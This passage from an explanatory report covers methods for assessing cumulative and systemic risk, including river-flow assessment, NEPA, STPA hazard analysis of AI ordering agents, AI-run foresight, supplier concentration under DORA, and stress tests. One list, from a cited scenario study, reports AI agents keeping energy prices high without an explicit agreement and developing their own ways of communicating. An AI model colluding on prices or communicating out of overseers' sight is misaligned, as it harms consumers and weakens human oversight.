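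Rebound can also appear outside the activity that became more efficient. *Tackling "AI against sustainability* (2026) notes that digital technology can increase demand for oil and gas by lowering the cost of extracting them. An assessment of a drilling company's software might show less energy used per barrel but leave out the emissions from burning the additional barrels.

### Cumulative effects on one river

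Life-cycle assessment traces a product's impacts wherever they occur. Cumulative effects assessment starts from a shared resource, such as a river or a species, and estimates how much a project adds to the other pressures on it. The assessor chooses the resource and the period to cover, lists past, present and likely future pressures, and compares their combined effect with what the resource can withstand.

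Suppose the fish in a river need at least 60 per cent of its natural summer flow. Farms and towns already take 25 per cent, and five companies each plan a data centre whose cooling would take another 4 per cent. Each data centre, assessed separately against today's conditions, would leave 71 per cent, well above the minimum, but all five together would leave 55 per cent, which is too little.

Assessing the applications in order would stop the fourth data centre, because that centre would reduce the flow to 59 per cent. This protects the fish but gives the first three companies all the spare water, even if the fourth could use it better. A regional assessment made before any approval could divide the spare water among the companies or require cooling that uses less water at every site. It would need information about all five plans, which competing companies may want to keep secret.

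If an assessor uses the river's current, reduced flow as the baseline for each new project and accepts any project that takes less than 5 per cent of it, a long series of accepted projects could take most of the river's water.

### The Seven County decision

In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. In May 2025, the Supreme Court limited which effects such a study must cover in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The case concerned an 88-mile railway from the Uinta Basin, an oil-producing area of Utah.

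The Surface Transportation Board approved a railway without fully analysing the oil drilling it might encourage or the refining that would follow, and an appeals court found the analysis inadequate. ELR's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025) reports that the Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0. The Court held that courts must give agencies substantial deference, and that NEPA did not require the board to consider projects separate in time or place from the railway. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Limits Scope of Environmental Review Under NEPA* notes that three of the eight justices concurred separately.

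The ruling removed a duty but did not forbid agencies from looking further. It also did not exempt a project's own distant effects, such as pollution that a river carries many miles downstream.

One argument for the limit is that the railway board does not license oil wells or refineries. According to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*, the Court reaffirmed that an agency need not analyse effects it has no power to prevent. Another is that forecasts of distant effects are uncertain, and each one gives opponents another point to challenge in court, which can delay useful projects as well as harmful ones.

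The opposing argument is that a study of only the track and trains omits much of the reason for building the line. If the railway causes more oil to be extracted, a consequential assessment has to count that extra oil. Sive, Paget & Riesel's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Scope of Federal Agency Review Under NEPA* observes that climate effects are often remote, indirect and spread across a whole sector, so the limit especially affects them. The Trump administration had also rescinded the government-wide NEPA regulations in April 2025. Foley Hoag's *Supreme Court Holds That Agencies Have “Substantial” Discretion* suggests that the decision could shorten and weaken reviews.

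The point about authority is a good reason not to make a railway regulator responsible for oil policy, but a weaker reason to leave the combined effect unstudied, since wells, railways and refineries may each fall under a different agency. NEPA is also of little use for most automated actions, because a firm needs no federal approval to switch on route-planning software.

### How accurate the forecasts are

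An audit can compare an environmental forecast with what happened after construction. *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, from EIANZ, the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, says only a handful of studies have tried this.

The best-known early audit is Buckley's *Auditing the precision and accuracy of environmental impact predictions in Australia*, from 1991. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's Assessing the Assessments* reports that Buckley reviewed 181 impact statements and found the predictions less than 50 per cent accurate.

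Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000) reached a more favourable result in *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*. They used site visits, interviews and documents to check 865 predictions for 28 projects in the United Kingdom.

| Result | Predictions | Share of all 865 |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate or nearly accurate | 383 | 44% |
| Inaccurate | 105 | 12% |
| Impossible to audit | 377 | 44% |

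Of the auditable predictions, 79 per cent were accurate or nearly so. The rate for all 865 could be anywhere from 44 to 88 per cent, depending on how accurate the rest were. The British and Australian percentages may not be comparable either. A percentage can be the share of predictions judged "nearly accurate", which depends on how much error the auditor tolerates, or it can measure how close the predicted size of an impact was to the actual size.

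The Australian Conservation Foundation, a campaign group, reported that one in five fossil fuel projects emitted far more greenhouse gas a year than their developers had estimated, in some years up to 20 times as much (The Conversation, *1 in 5 fossil fuel projects overshoot their original estimations for emissions*). Errors of that size could easily outweigh many accurate forecasts, so the percentage of correct predictions is a poor guide to the total harm missed.

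These scores cover only predicted effects, so an impact statement could get every forecast right and still omit the most damaging effect. Vague wording also makes auditing harder. "Traffic will not increase significantly" is difficult to mark as right or wrong, whereas "no more than 200 additional van trips a day at this junction by 2028" can be checked with two traffic counts, one before the service starts and one in 2028.

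## Structured expert analysis before deployment

In structured expert analysis, people work through a fixed set of questions about a system that may not exist yet, to make their forecasts of harm more complete. Some methods start from the system's design and others from its possible consequences.

### How STPA works

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the design. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has developed it since 2004. In her view, most accidents in complex systems come from unsafe interactions and poor control rather than from a broken part. An analyst takes four steps:

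1. Name the losses that nobody should have to accept, such as a death or a long power cut.
2. Draw who controls what, and what information each controller gets back.
3. List the control actions (orders or commands) that could lead to a loss.
4. Find out how each of those unsafe actions could come about.

The third step has a checklist of four ways a control action can be unsafe, which Sulaman, Beer and colleagues explain in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2017). The controller may give the action when it should not, fail to give it when it should, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or too late.

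### An agent that reorders stock

Suppose 200 shops with different owners use the same AI agent to reorder bottled water from one supplier. Each shop normally sells 10 cases a day, and the supplier can deliver 2,400 cases a day, a fifth more than the shops need.

The analyst first lists the losses, including the two a shopkeeper would name (empty shelves and unsold stock). The supplier also serves a care home that orders by phone, so the analyst adds a third loss, that people who depend on the water cannot get it.

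The next step is a diagram in which each owner sets a target for the agent, the agent sends orders to the supplier, and the supplier sends water to the shop. The agent receives the shop's sales figures and the size of each delivery. It does not see the supplier's stock or the other shops' orders, and the supplier does not see the shops' sales.

The agent's only control action is an order, so the third step produces a short table.

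| How the order is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Given | The agent raises its order after a short delivery, while the supplier is rationing |
| Withheld | The agent orders nothing because it counts water that the supplier has promised but not sent |
| Mistimed | All 200 agents order within minutes of the same weather forecast |
| Prolonged | The agent keeps ordering for a heatwave after the weather has cooled |

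In the first row, each shop needs 20 cases a day during a heatwave, so the agents order 4,000 in total. The supplier gives every customer the same share of its order, at first 60 per cent. Each agent then divides the 20 cases it needs by 0.6 and raises its next order to 33. The supplier's stock has not grown, so the share falls and the agents raise their orders again. The care home keeps ordering the 20 cases it needs, so it receives fewer as the share falls.

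| Day | Each agent orders | All shops order | Share supplied | Each shop gets | The care home gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4,000 | 60% | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 33 | 6,667 | 36% | 12 | 7 |
| 3 | 56 | 11,111 | 22% | 12 | 4 |

No part has failed. The agents forecast demand correctly, their messages arrive, and the supplier follows its rule. But by the third day the care home gets a fifth of the water it needs, and the supplier receives orders for almost three times as much as its customers want.

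The fourth step traces this to missing information. Each agent treats the share of its order that the supplier fills as a fact about the supplier, although the agents' own orders determine it. The supplier could remove the hazard by dividing its stock in proportion to each customer's normal purchases. A customer who usually buys 10 cases would then get about 12, however many it ordered.

An analyst using STPA will find this hazard only if the diagram includes more than one shop and the list of losses extends beyond the shops. With one shop in the diagram, ordering more after a short delivery looks like a sensible correction. If the list covered only the shops' losses, the order inflation would seem harmless, because every shop gets 12 cases a day throughout. STPA also doesn't estimate probability, so an operator would still need weather records and the supplier's delivery data to judge how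 often such a shortage could occur.

### Comparisons with failure mode and effects analysis

Sulaman and colleagues compared STPA with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which starts from a list of parts. They applied both to a system that warns a driver of an imminent collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. One researcher had already analysed the system with STPA. A second, who had experience with safety-critical systems, used FMEA on the same documents without looking at the earlier results.

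| | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Found with FMEA | 21 |
| Found with STPA | 22 |
| Found with both | 13 |
| Different hazards in total | 30 |

FMEA and STPA found almost the same number of hazards in about the same time, but each found some that the other missed, eight for FMEA and nine for STPA. Some of that difference may come from the analysts, since a different person used each method. The counts also depend on how finely an analyst divides hazards. For example, two of the STPA hazards each matched two in the FMEA.

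The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both analysts missed. FMEA found 13 of the 22 STPA hazards, or 59 per cent. If the 21 hazards it found in total were also 59 per cent of all hazards, there were about 36, and five or six escaped both methods. The real number is probably higher, because both methods are likely to find the obvious hazards and miss the obscure ones.

STPA did better in an experiment at the University of Stuttgart. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) divided 21 students into three groups and asked them to list safety requirements for software. Each group used STPA, FMEA and fault trees once, each time on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision warning.

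| Method | Average share of all requirements listed | Average share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

STPA took 23 per cent longer than FMEA and produced 36 per cent more requirements. The differences in the first column were statistically significant, but they come from only nine group reports, and most of the students had little experience of safety analysis.

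The three shares in the first column add up to 100 per cent, which is possible only if no two methods produced the same requirement or if the total counts shared requirements twice. Double counting seems more likely, given how much Sulaman and colleagues' two lists overlapped. The column would then show only the relative lengths of the lists, not how many requirements STPA added to those FMEA had found. Neither study checked its lists against real accidents.

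Supporters of STPA have run many of the comparisons. Sulaman and colleagues note that the earlier comparisons with methods such as FMEA came from people who had introduced STPA or helped to develop it. In one of those, on a procedure for aircraft changing altitude over oceans, the analysts reported 19 safety requirements that were missing from the official documents. Leveson and her colleagues compared STPA with a standard aerospace procedure and found that it identified hazards the procedure omitted. The Stuttgart experiment was less closely tied to STPA's supporters, though one of the three people who piloted its design was developing software for STPA. Advocates may know their method best, but they may also work harder with it than with its rival. The comparison by outsiders found the smallest difference.

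*Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun, Li and Zio, 2022) assessed four methods on automatic emergency brakes, including the guide-word method HAZOP, and discussed how to combine them. Because the methods' findings overlapped only partly in the collision-avoidance study, using two methods seems sensible where an operator has the resources. None of these studies used a case like the 200 shops. It is still untested whether STPA is better than FMEA at finding hazards that many separate firms create together.

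### STPA for AI systems

Engineers have recently begun to apply STPA to AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that developers of the most capable models would get better information for their risk assessments from STPA than from unstructured discussion. One reason is that hazards can arise in the system around a model as well as inside the model.

The paper also cites a rare comparison with real events. In a pilot study at Google, two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. If the company had done the analysis at the outset, finding these defects would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is stronger evidence than the number of problems an analysis lists, but the judgement was made with hindsight, and one of the two people who reported it, John Thomas, has also published work on STPA with Leveson.

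*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that performs hazard analysis. The paper identifies hazards including unlogged requests to the language model, instructions that change between runs, and reports emailed with unresolved errors. All of them arise in the software around the model, so a better model would not remove them.

The cost of STPA has limited its use, and language models could lower that cost. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents free software that uses language models for parts of the analysis. The paper reports high accuracy on STPA models that engineers and researchers had built, but the software's developers ran this test themselves. If several firms use the same language model for hazard analysis, they could all overlook the same hazard.

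### The Futures Wheel

STPA examines a design and the commands that pass through it. It is less suited to slow changes in what people know, buy or expect. For those, a group can use the Futures Wheel, which the futurist Jerome Glenn described in 1972.

The group writes a change in the middle of a sheet of paper and asks, "If this occurs, then what happens next?" It writes the answers in a ring around the change, then asks the same question about each answer and adds a second ring. Three rounds are usually enough. In the last round, the group often returns to the original subject and asks what new risks and benefits have emerged.

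For the stock-ordering agent, a first-round answer might be that the supplier gets steadier orders. In the second round, the supplier relies on those orders and gives up some of its spare stock. In the third, a heatwave leads to rationing sooner than before. The STPA diagram above treats the supplier's capacity as fixed, so it would not show that the agents might gradually reduce it. The wheel would probably not show the growing orders, because they depend on exactly what information each agent has.

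### A Futures Wheel run by AI agents

*Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia et al., CHI, 2026) tested whether AI agents could carry out the process. It covered four uses of AI at different stages of development: a chatbot companion, a talking toy that teaches children science, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and a conceptual app that would match people who want to end their lives with service providers.

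Six agents, all built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, worked separately through three rounds. Each had a one-word attitude to AI, such as "alarmed", "curious" or "enthusiastic". In an early trial without these attitudes, over 90 per cent of the final consequences were risks. Each agent then sorted the consequences it had identified into risks and benefits, and another model removed duplicates. The researchers ran the whole process 30 times for each use.

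For comparison, 42 experts and 42 laypeople each completed a wheel on a computer. Some worked alone, and others could ask an AI for suggestions. A separate group of 170 experts rated the risks the agents identified, and another 120 rated the risks people identified, without knowing whether they came from an AI or a person.

| Who listed the risks | Risks per use of AI | Share judged systemic |
|---|---|---|
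| AI agents | 27–47 on average | 93% |
| People without AI | 7–20 | 12–43%, with one exception at 100% |
| People with AI | 13–32 | 43–63% |

The agents clearly produced more, but the count overstates the difference because it includes near-duplicates. The list for the chatbot companion contains "Widespread mental health decline burdens healthcare systems" and two other entries with nearly the same meaning. The percentages for people can also be unstable. Experts without AI listed as few as seven risks for one use, so a single risk changes the share by 14 percentage points.

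The wording of the agents' risks may explain part of their high score. The agents' instructions defined "systemic consequence", and the raters had a definition of systemic risk to refer to. Many of the agents' risks contain words such as "globally" or "widespread", which make them sound systemic whether or not the technology could cause them.

Seven specialists examined the lists for the three less mature uses in detail. They were more sceptical, judging about 75 per cent of the agents' risks to be systemic. One doubted that griefbots could cause "a collapse of social cohesion". Others dismissed risks as vague or applicable to any AI. But several found a ready-made list helpful for getting started, and one said it included risks that he or she had never considered in that way.

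The specialists also added 19 risks. One was that a child might tell the toy about abuse and the message would never reach a school or the police. Another was electronic waste from discarded toys. The agents had produced no environmental risks for any of the four uses, so a company that relied on them alone would have missed the kind of accumulated effect that environmental accounting measures.

Expert opinion was the only test of quality. On a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), the agents' risks averaged between 3.57 and 3.84, depending on the use. Fröhling and colleagues describe this as at least "likely", although the averages fall between the midpoint, 3, and 4. The chatbot companion is already in wide use, so researchers could compare its list of risks with health statistics and incident reports. This would show whether the raters can tell likely risks from merely plausible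 ones.

### Scenarios of interacting AI agents

A group can also write a detailed scenario of a particular system and look for ways it could go wrong. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov did this at Fraunhofer FOKUS, a research institute in Berlin, in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (December 2025). They studied risks that arise only when several agents interact, counting people and organisations as agents. They note that good behaviour by each component does not guarantee a good result for the whole.

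They wrote one scenario about a smart grid, in which AI agents trade and manage electricity, and one about social welfare. The scenarios contain five patterns:

- trading agents copy one another and make prices unstable
- agents keep energy prices high without an explicit agreement
- different kinds of agents interact and make the market chaotic
- agents develop their own ways of communicating
- agents in the welfare system come to score people, although nobody set up a scoring system

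Darius and colleagues created a notation called Agentology to show how such patterns arise. It has two types of diagram for the structure and behaviour of a group of interacting agents. An STPA diagram shows who controls whom, but many of these agents have no authority over one another. Darius and colleagues also use an existing classification of emergent behaviour (behaviour of the whole that nobody can deduce from its parts) to identify which types can produce systemic risks. They then group the risks from the scenarios and from earlier research into a taxonomy.

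The study identifies risks but does not estimate how often they occur. The evidence for its patterns is also uneven. The pricing experiments and the German petrol study offer some evidence of high prices without an agreement, but the studies covered so far offer no comparable field evidence for the welfare scenario. An assessor who gave all five patterns equal weight because they appear in the same taxonomy would overlook this difference in evidence.

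### Long lists and plausible stories

These methods are most useful before a system has produced any data. The analyst of the 200 shops needed only a description of who orders from whom, and could have found the hazard before the first agent placed an order. Changing the supplier's rationing rule then would take little effort. Records from a heatwave would provide better evidence, but by then the care home would already have had a shortage.

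However, the lists can grow without limit. If every consequence on a Futures Wheel leads to four more, three rounds produce 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 consequences, and a fourth adds 256. STPA produces a limited list because each control action in the diagram can be unsafe in only a few ways. In the collision-avoidance study, 14 commands and signals led to 22 hazards. But because STPA examines only what is in the diagram, it misses whatever the analyst leaves out.

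A good story can also make a consequence seem more likely than it is. In one of the griefbot chains, families begin to talk to avatars of the dead, relatives sue one another over misuse, and the courts become overloaded. Suppose each step has a 60 per cent chance once the previous one has happened. Each is then more likely than not, but the chance of all three is 0.6³, or about 22 per cent. The courts could become overloaded for other reasons, but that would not be an effect of the griefbot. Fröhling and colleagues' raters saw only the final risk and its impact, so they had no intermediate steps whose probabilities they could multiply. Asking experts about each step separately would at least show where they disagree.

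Few studies compare such lists with what later happened, although audits of environmental predictions have shown that it can be done. If entries were as specific as "during a shortage, total orders will exceed twice the shops' sales for three days", an auditor could calculate the share of entries that came true and the share of harmful events that were on the list. Suppose a list has 40 entries, five of them occur within two years, and three other harmful events occur that nobody had listed. Then one entry in eight came true, and the list covered five of the eight events. Adding entries can never lower the second figure, but it usually lowers the first, so reporting only the first would reward very short lists and reporting only the second would reward very long ones.

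Even together, the two figures can underrate a good list. If the supplier reads the analysis and changes its rationing rule, the predicted surge in orders never occurs, and the entry looks like a false alarm. The auditor therefore has to record which hazards the operator removed and score them separately.

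## Dependency maps and stress tests

A dependency map records who relies on whom, including the suppliers' own suppliers. The analyst of the 200 shops could find the water shortage because such a map showed every shop ordering from one supplier, but in most industries nobody has drawn one. In a stress test, analysts remove one part of the mapped system, on paper or in reality, and trace the consequences.

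### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

A monopoly scores 1, and *n* equal suppliers score 1/*n*. Suppose 100 clinics buy their appointment software from five vendors, 20 clinics from each. The index is 5 × 0.2² = 0.2, the lowest possible with five vendors. But if four of the vendors run their software on one cloud provider and the fifth uses another, the cloud providers' shares are 80 and 20 per cent, and the index for cloud providers is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

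The index is the chance that two random picks from the 100 clinics, where the same clinic can be picked twice, depend on the same supplier and so are exposed to the same outage. That chance is one in five for vendors and about two in three for cloud providers. A clinic that assessed its own suppliers carefully might learn which cloud its vendor uses, but it would have no reason to ask about the other 99 clinics.

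The result depends on the layer the analyst chooses. If both cloud providers rent space in the same building, the index for buildings is 1, and the second provider gives little protection against a fire there. The index also doesn't measure how easily customers can switch. In a day-long outage, a clinic that can move to another provider in an hour loses an hour of service, and a clinic that needs six months to move loses the whole day, but the market shares are the same in both cases.

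Using market shares also assumes that the suppliers do the same job. Suppose instead that every clinic needs all five vendors, for five different essential tasks, and spends the same on each. The index is still 0.2, but now the failure of any one vendor closes all 100 clinics. If each vendor is down 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all the clinics are closed 4.9 per cent of the time. CrowdStrike's update is a similar case, because the small share of Windows machines that crashed included many doing essential work.

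Analysts often have only the combined share of the largest suppliers, which is not enough to calculate the index. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) cites figures that give the top four providers of financial risk management systems more than half the market. If the four held exactly half, the index could range from about 0.06 to about 0.25, depending on how they divided that half.

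### The EU's register of suppliers

Dependency mapping is most developed in finance. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of all their IT service contracts. Firms report it to their supervisor every year and on request, according to Mondaq's *ESMA Published Its Work Programme For 2027*. They also report the subcontractors behind the most important services and how hard each supplier would be to replace. A supervisor who combines the registers could therefore discover that four vendors share a cloud provider.

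Dependency maps work only if firms know and correctly record their own suppliers. In a 2024 trial, about 1,000 firms submitted registers of their suppliers, and only 6.5 per cent passed all 116 quality checks. Half of the rest failed fewer than five checks, but even one wrong company identifier can make a shared supplier look like two.

The EU's supervisory authorities for banks, insurers and markets use the registers to decide which suppliers are critical. RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* describes 10 per cent thresholds for a supplier's reach among financial firms and for the difficulty of replacing it. The authorities published their first list in November 2025 (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). It includes the big American cloud companies as well as Equinix and Digital Realty, which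 own data-centre buildings, so it covers at least one layer below the cloud.

Once a supplier is designated, an overseer can demand information from it, inspect its sites and make recommendations, which the supplier may decline to follow. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators' control over cloud providers could remain limited even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries.

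Third parties caused a third of the IT failures covered in the first annual report under DORA (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). That share is large enough to justify the register, but it does not show how many firms lost the same supplier at the same time.

In September 2026, the European Banking Authority published guidelines that extend supplier registers beyond IT, but it has not yet set a start date. Legal 500's *Beyond Outsourcing* (2026) lists the exemptions, which include market information services, clearing and settlement, and payment networks. Other rules cover many of these, but an analyst who used only the new registers to map the financial system would miss some of its most widely shared services.

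### The UK's critical third parties

The UK began designating suppliers later but gave its regulators stronger powers. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* named Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Oracle as the first four "critical third parties" (CTPs), effective from 13 July 2026. The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* reported that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 in November.

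| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Critical suppliers, late 2026 | 19 | 9 |
| Who designates them | Three EU supervisory authorities | The Treasury |
| Main power over a supplier | Recommendations | Rules that regulators can enforce |
| Specialist AI developers among them | None | None |

The EU total comes from National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*, which compared the two regimes in July. UK oversight covers only the services that matter to the whole financial sector, and banks remain responsible for the risks from their own suppliers. The regulators have not settled who will pay for the oversight. They want views by 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

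Reuters' *Le Royaume-Uni désigne la plateforme Aladdin de BlackRock et Bloomberg* reported that BlackRock is on the list for Aladdin, a platform on which many investment firms manage their portfolios. The regime is meant to keep such a platform running. It does not address the risk that Aladdin's users, looking at similar risk figures, could all decide to sell the same assets.

The payments company Form3 says it runs on several clouds at once so that payments continue if one fails. A dependency map with a line from Form3 to each cloud would make it look more exposed than a rival that uses only one, unless the map also recorded that Form3 can run on any one of them.

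### What official reports say about AI

Cecchetti and colleagues wrote their report for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system. They observe that thousands of companies use AI that traces back to a very small number of providers. If many institutions rely on the same model or data, one flaw or corrupt update could make them fail together, and they may react to news in the same way. Cecchetti and colleagues think traditional stress tests capture this poorly because those tests track what banks owe one another.

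They matched 11 features of AI with five sources of systemic financial risk. Difficulty in monitoring AI adds to all five, while provider concentration and model uniformity each add to four. They say these counts do not measure how serious each risk is. They also do not consider the risks entirely new, because risk managers have long read the same textbooks and bought the same software.

Cecchetti and colleagues think existing financial rules are probably sufficient if regulators recalibrate them, but that provider concentration and model uniformity may require fundamental changes beyond the current rules for banks. Their confidence therefore seems weakest on the risks that shared AI creates. They read DORA too narrowly when they fault it for covering only suppliers' cloud services, since it also covers software and data analytics, but they are right that its purpose is to keep services running.

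The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across the major economies, reached similar conclusions in November 2024, naming dependence on a few AI suppliers and closer correlation between firms' market behaviour among the main weaknesses. In April 2025 the Bank of England's financial policy committee raised the same two concerns. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, said in July 2026 that critical suppliers "can introduce new forms of systemic risk", according to International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*.

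None of these bodies can yet say how concentrated the use of AI in finance is. Cecchetti and colleagues want clearer information even on how widely the sector uses AI. The FSB reported in October 2025 that authorities were at an early stage of monitoring it and lacked common definitions and internationally comparable data. The best British evidence comes from surveys of firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. The latest survey found third-party AI in 53 per cent of high-materiality systems (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). That percentage does not measure concentration, because it would be the same whether one developer or fifty supplied the AI.

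To calculate an index, regulators would need to know which developer's model is inside each product a bank buys, and the bank itself may not know. As Reed and colleagues point out, the developer does not know how customers will use its model, and nobody along the chain sees all of it.

Detecting similar behaviour requires another kind of data. In the pricing experiments, a few lines of instructions changed how agents using the same model behaved, so two banks that share a model may still trade differently. Regulators would have to compare the firms' positions, or ask what each would do in a crisis.

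A parliamentary committee recommended in January 2026 that the Treasury designate critical AI and cloud providers. After the first four designations, the committee said that specific AI firms might need to follow, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*. The EU's AI Act does not address banks' dependence on AI providers, because its systemic-risk duties are based on a model's capabilities rather than on how many banks would stop operating without it.

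### How much one institution adds to the system's losses

Economists have also tried to measure the danger a single bank poses to all the others. In 2008, Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier proposed CoVaR, which builds on "value at risk", the loss that a bank or a market exceeds only on its worst days, for example the worst 1 per cent. CoVaR is the value at risk of the whole financial system when a particular bank is in distress. If the system's value at risk is £10 billion when that bank has an ordinary day and £16 billion when it is in distress, the bank's contribution is the difference, £6 billion.

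The difference shows that the bank and the system do badly at the same time, but not that the bank causes the system's losses, since the same bad news may have hurt both.

SRISK, which Christian Brownlees and Robert Engle developed with colleagues, estimates how much capital a bank would lack after a severe fall in share prices, typically 40 per cent over six months:

SRISK = *k*(D + E) − E

Here D is the bank's debt, E is the market value of its shares after the fall, and *k* is the proportion of D + E that its own capital should cover. Take a bank with £950 billion of debt whose shares drop from £100 billion to £40 billion in the crisis. If *k* is 8 per cent, it should have 0.08 × 990 = £79.2 billion of capital, so it is £39.2 billion short. Adding up all the banks' shortfalls gives the total for the system and each bank's share of it.

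Brownlees and Engle found that SRISK would have ranked Lehman Brothers, Bear Stearns and Fannie Mae among the most dangerous American institutions as early as 2005, but they designed the measure after the crisis, when they already knew which institutions had failed. Sylvain Benoit and colleagues compared several such measures in 2013 and found that different measures picked out different institutions, and that the rankings were much like those from simpler figures such as a bank's debt or its sensitivity to the market. Jon Danielsson and colleagues found the estimates too uncertain to separate risky banks from safe ones reliably.

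Both measures also depend on market prices, which are often calm while a crisis is building. Adrian and Brunnermeier therefore made a forward-looking version of CoVaR from slower-changing characteristics such as a bank's size and borrowing. With data up to the end of 2006, it would have predicted a little over a third of the contributions they later measured in the crisis.

Market prices are even less useful for a software supplier. An outage can halt work at thousands of customers but cost the supplier very little, so its share price may hardly move. An analyst could still compare customers' losses on days when the supplier is down with their losses on other days. But if the supplier has never had a serious outage, the analyst has to calculate the losses one would cause.

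### Stress tests

That calculation is a stress test. The analyst chooses a shock, works out what it stops directly, then traces how people and systems respond. Suppose each of the 100 clinics normally sees 100 patients a day and could fit in 20 more. When a clinic's software fails, it closes for the day, and the 10% of its patients who need urgent care go to the clinics that are still open.

| | One vendor fails | The larger cloud provider fails |
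|---|---|---|
| Clinics closed | 20 | 80 |
| Urgent patients who need another clinic | 200 | 800 |
| Spare places at open clinics | 1,600 | 400 |
| Urgent patients without care | 0 | 400 |

The larger shock closes four times as many clinics, but 400 people go without care because of the second-round effect. That number depends on spare capacity, which the index of 0.68 does not measure. A fuller test would run another round. If all four vendors tried to move to the smaller cloud provider on the same day, they might overload it and close the last 20 clinics too.

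The Bank of England published the results of its system-wide exploratory scenario in November 2024. About 50 banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and other firms described what they would do during ten days of severe market turmoil. The Bank combined their answers and ran a second round, in which firms responded to the effects of one another's actions. In the scenario, the market for British government bonds coped better than it had in 2022, partly because pension funds had since built larger buffers, but the market for company bonds came under heavy strain. Some funds also planned to borrow from banks that did not expect to lend them more.

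No single firm's risk assessment would show such a mismatch, because a plan to borrow looks sensible until someone checks whether the lender would lend. The exercise still relied on what firms said they would do, and traders may act differently when they are frightened.

### Deliberate fault injection

Engineers can also cause failures on purpose, a practice known as chaos engineering. Netflix made it famous with Chaos Monkey, a program that randomly shuts down the company's own servers during working hours, when staff are there to respond. The engineers first define normal service, for example by the number of videos that start each second, and predict that it will continue despite a fault. They then cause the fault in a small part of the system and stop the trial if customers begin to suffer.

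Netflix later practised losing an entire AWS region, a group of data centres in one area. In September 2015 AWS's DynamoDB database service failed in Northern Virginia, as it did again in October 2025. Netflix reported only a brief disruption in 2015 and credited its exercises. This was the company's own account, but an unplanned outage is a much harder test than a scheduled one.

The exercises prepared Netflix to move its traffic to another region while other customers did not move. If thousands of companies followed the same advice and moved to the same region in the same ten minutes, that region might not have enough capacity. Testing this would require a joint exercise, or at least a calculation that includes every company's plans.

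Small trials are safer, but they can hide a threshold. A trial that switched off five of 100 clinics would send 50 urgent patients to the other 95, which have 1,900 spare places, and everyone would get care. The organisers could repeat it every month without learning that an outage at 80 clinics would leave 400 people with nowhere to go.

### Shocks that nobody chose

Critics usually object that stress tests cover only shocks somebody thought of. In its 2022 test of large banks, the US Federal Reserve assumed a deep recession with short-term interest rates close to zero, but rates rose steeply. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, after higher rates had cut the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The bank was not yet required to take the test, but the 2022 scenario would have missed its main weakness.

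A reverse stress test partly answers the objection by starting from the harm and working back to the smallest failure that would cause it. If *n* clinics close, 10*n* urgent patients need places at the remaining clinics, which have 20 × (100 − *n*) to spare. Those places run out once 67 clinics have closed. The analyst can then search the map for anything that at least 67 clinics have in common, without guessing how it might fail. The larger cloud provider is one example, and a login service or payment company that most of the clinics use might be another.

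The search finds only recorded links, and the threshold changes with circumstances. If a flu outbreak halves the spare places at each clinic, 50 closures are enough to fill them, so a supplier that serves 55 clinics and had looked safe becomes dangerous for the winter.

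## A working procedure compared with an ordinary risk assessment

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that installs security updates, and 1,000 organisations use it, including dental practices, town councils and a few hospitals. The agent can pass a separate risk assessment at every organisation, but assessing all 1,000 together might still show that it needs a different design.

### The ordinary assessment

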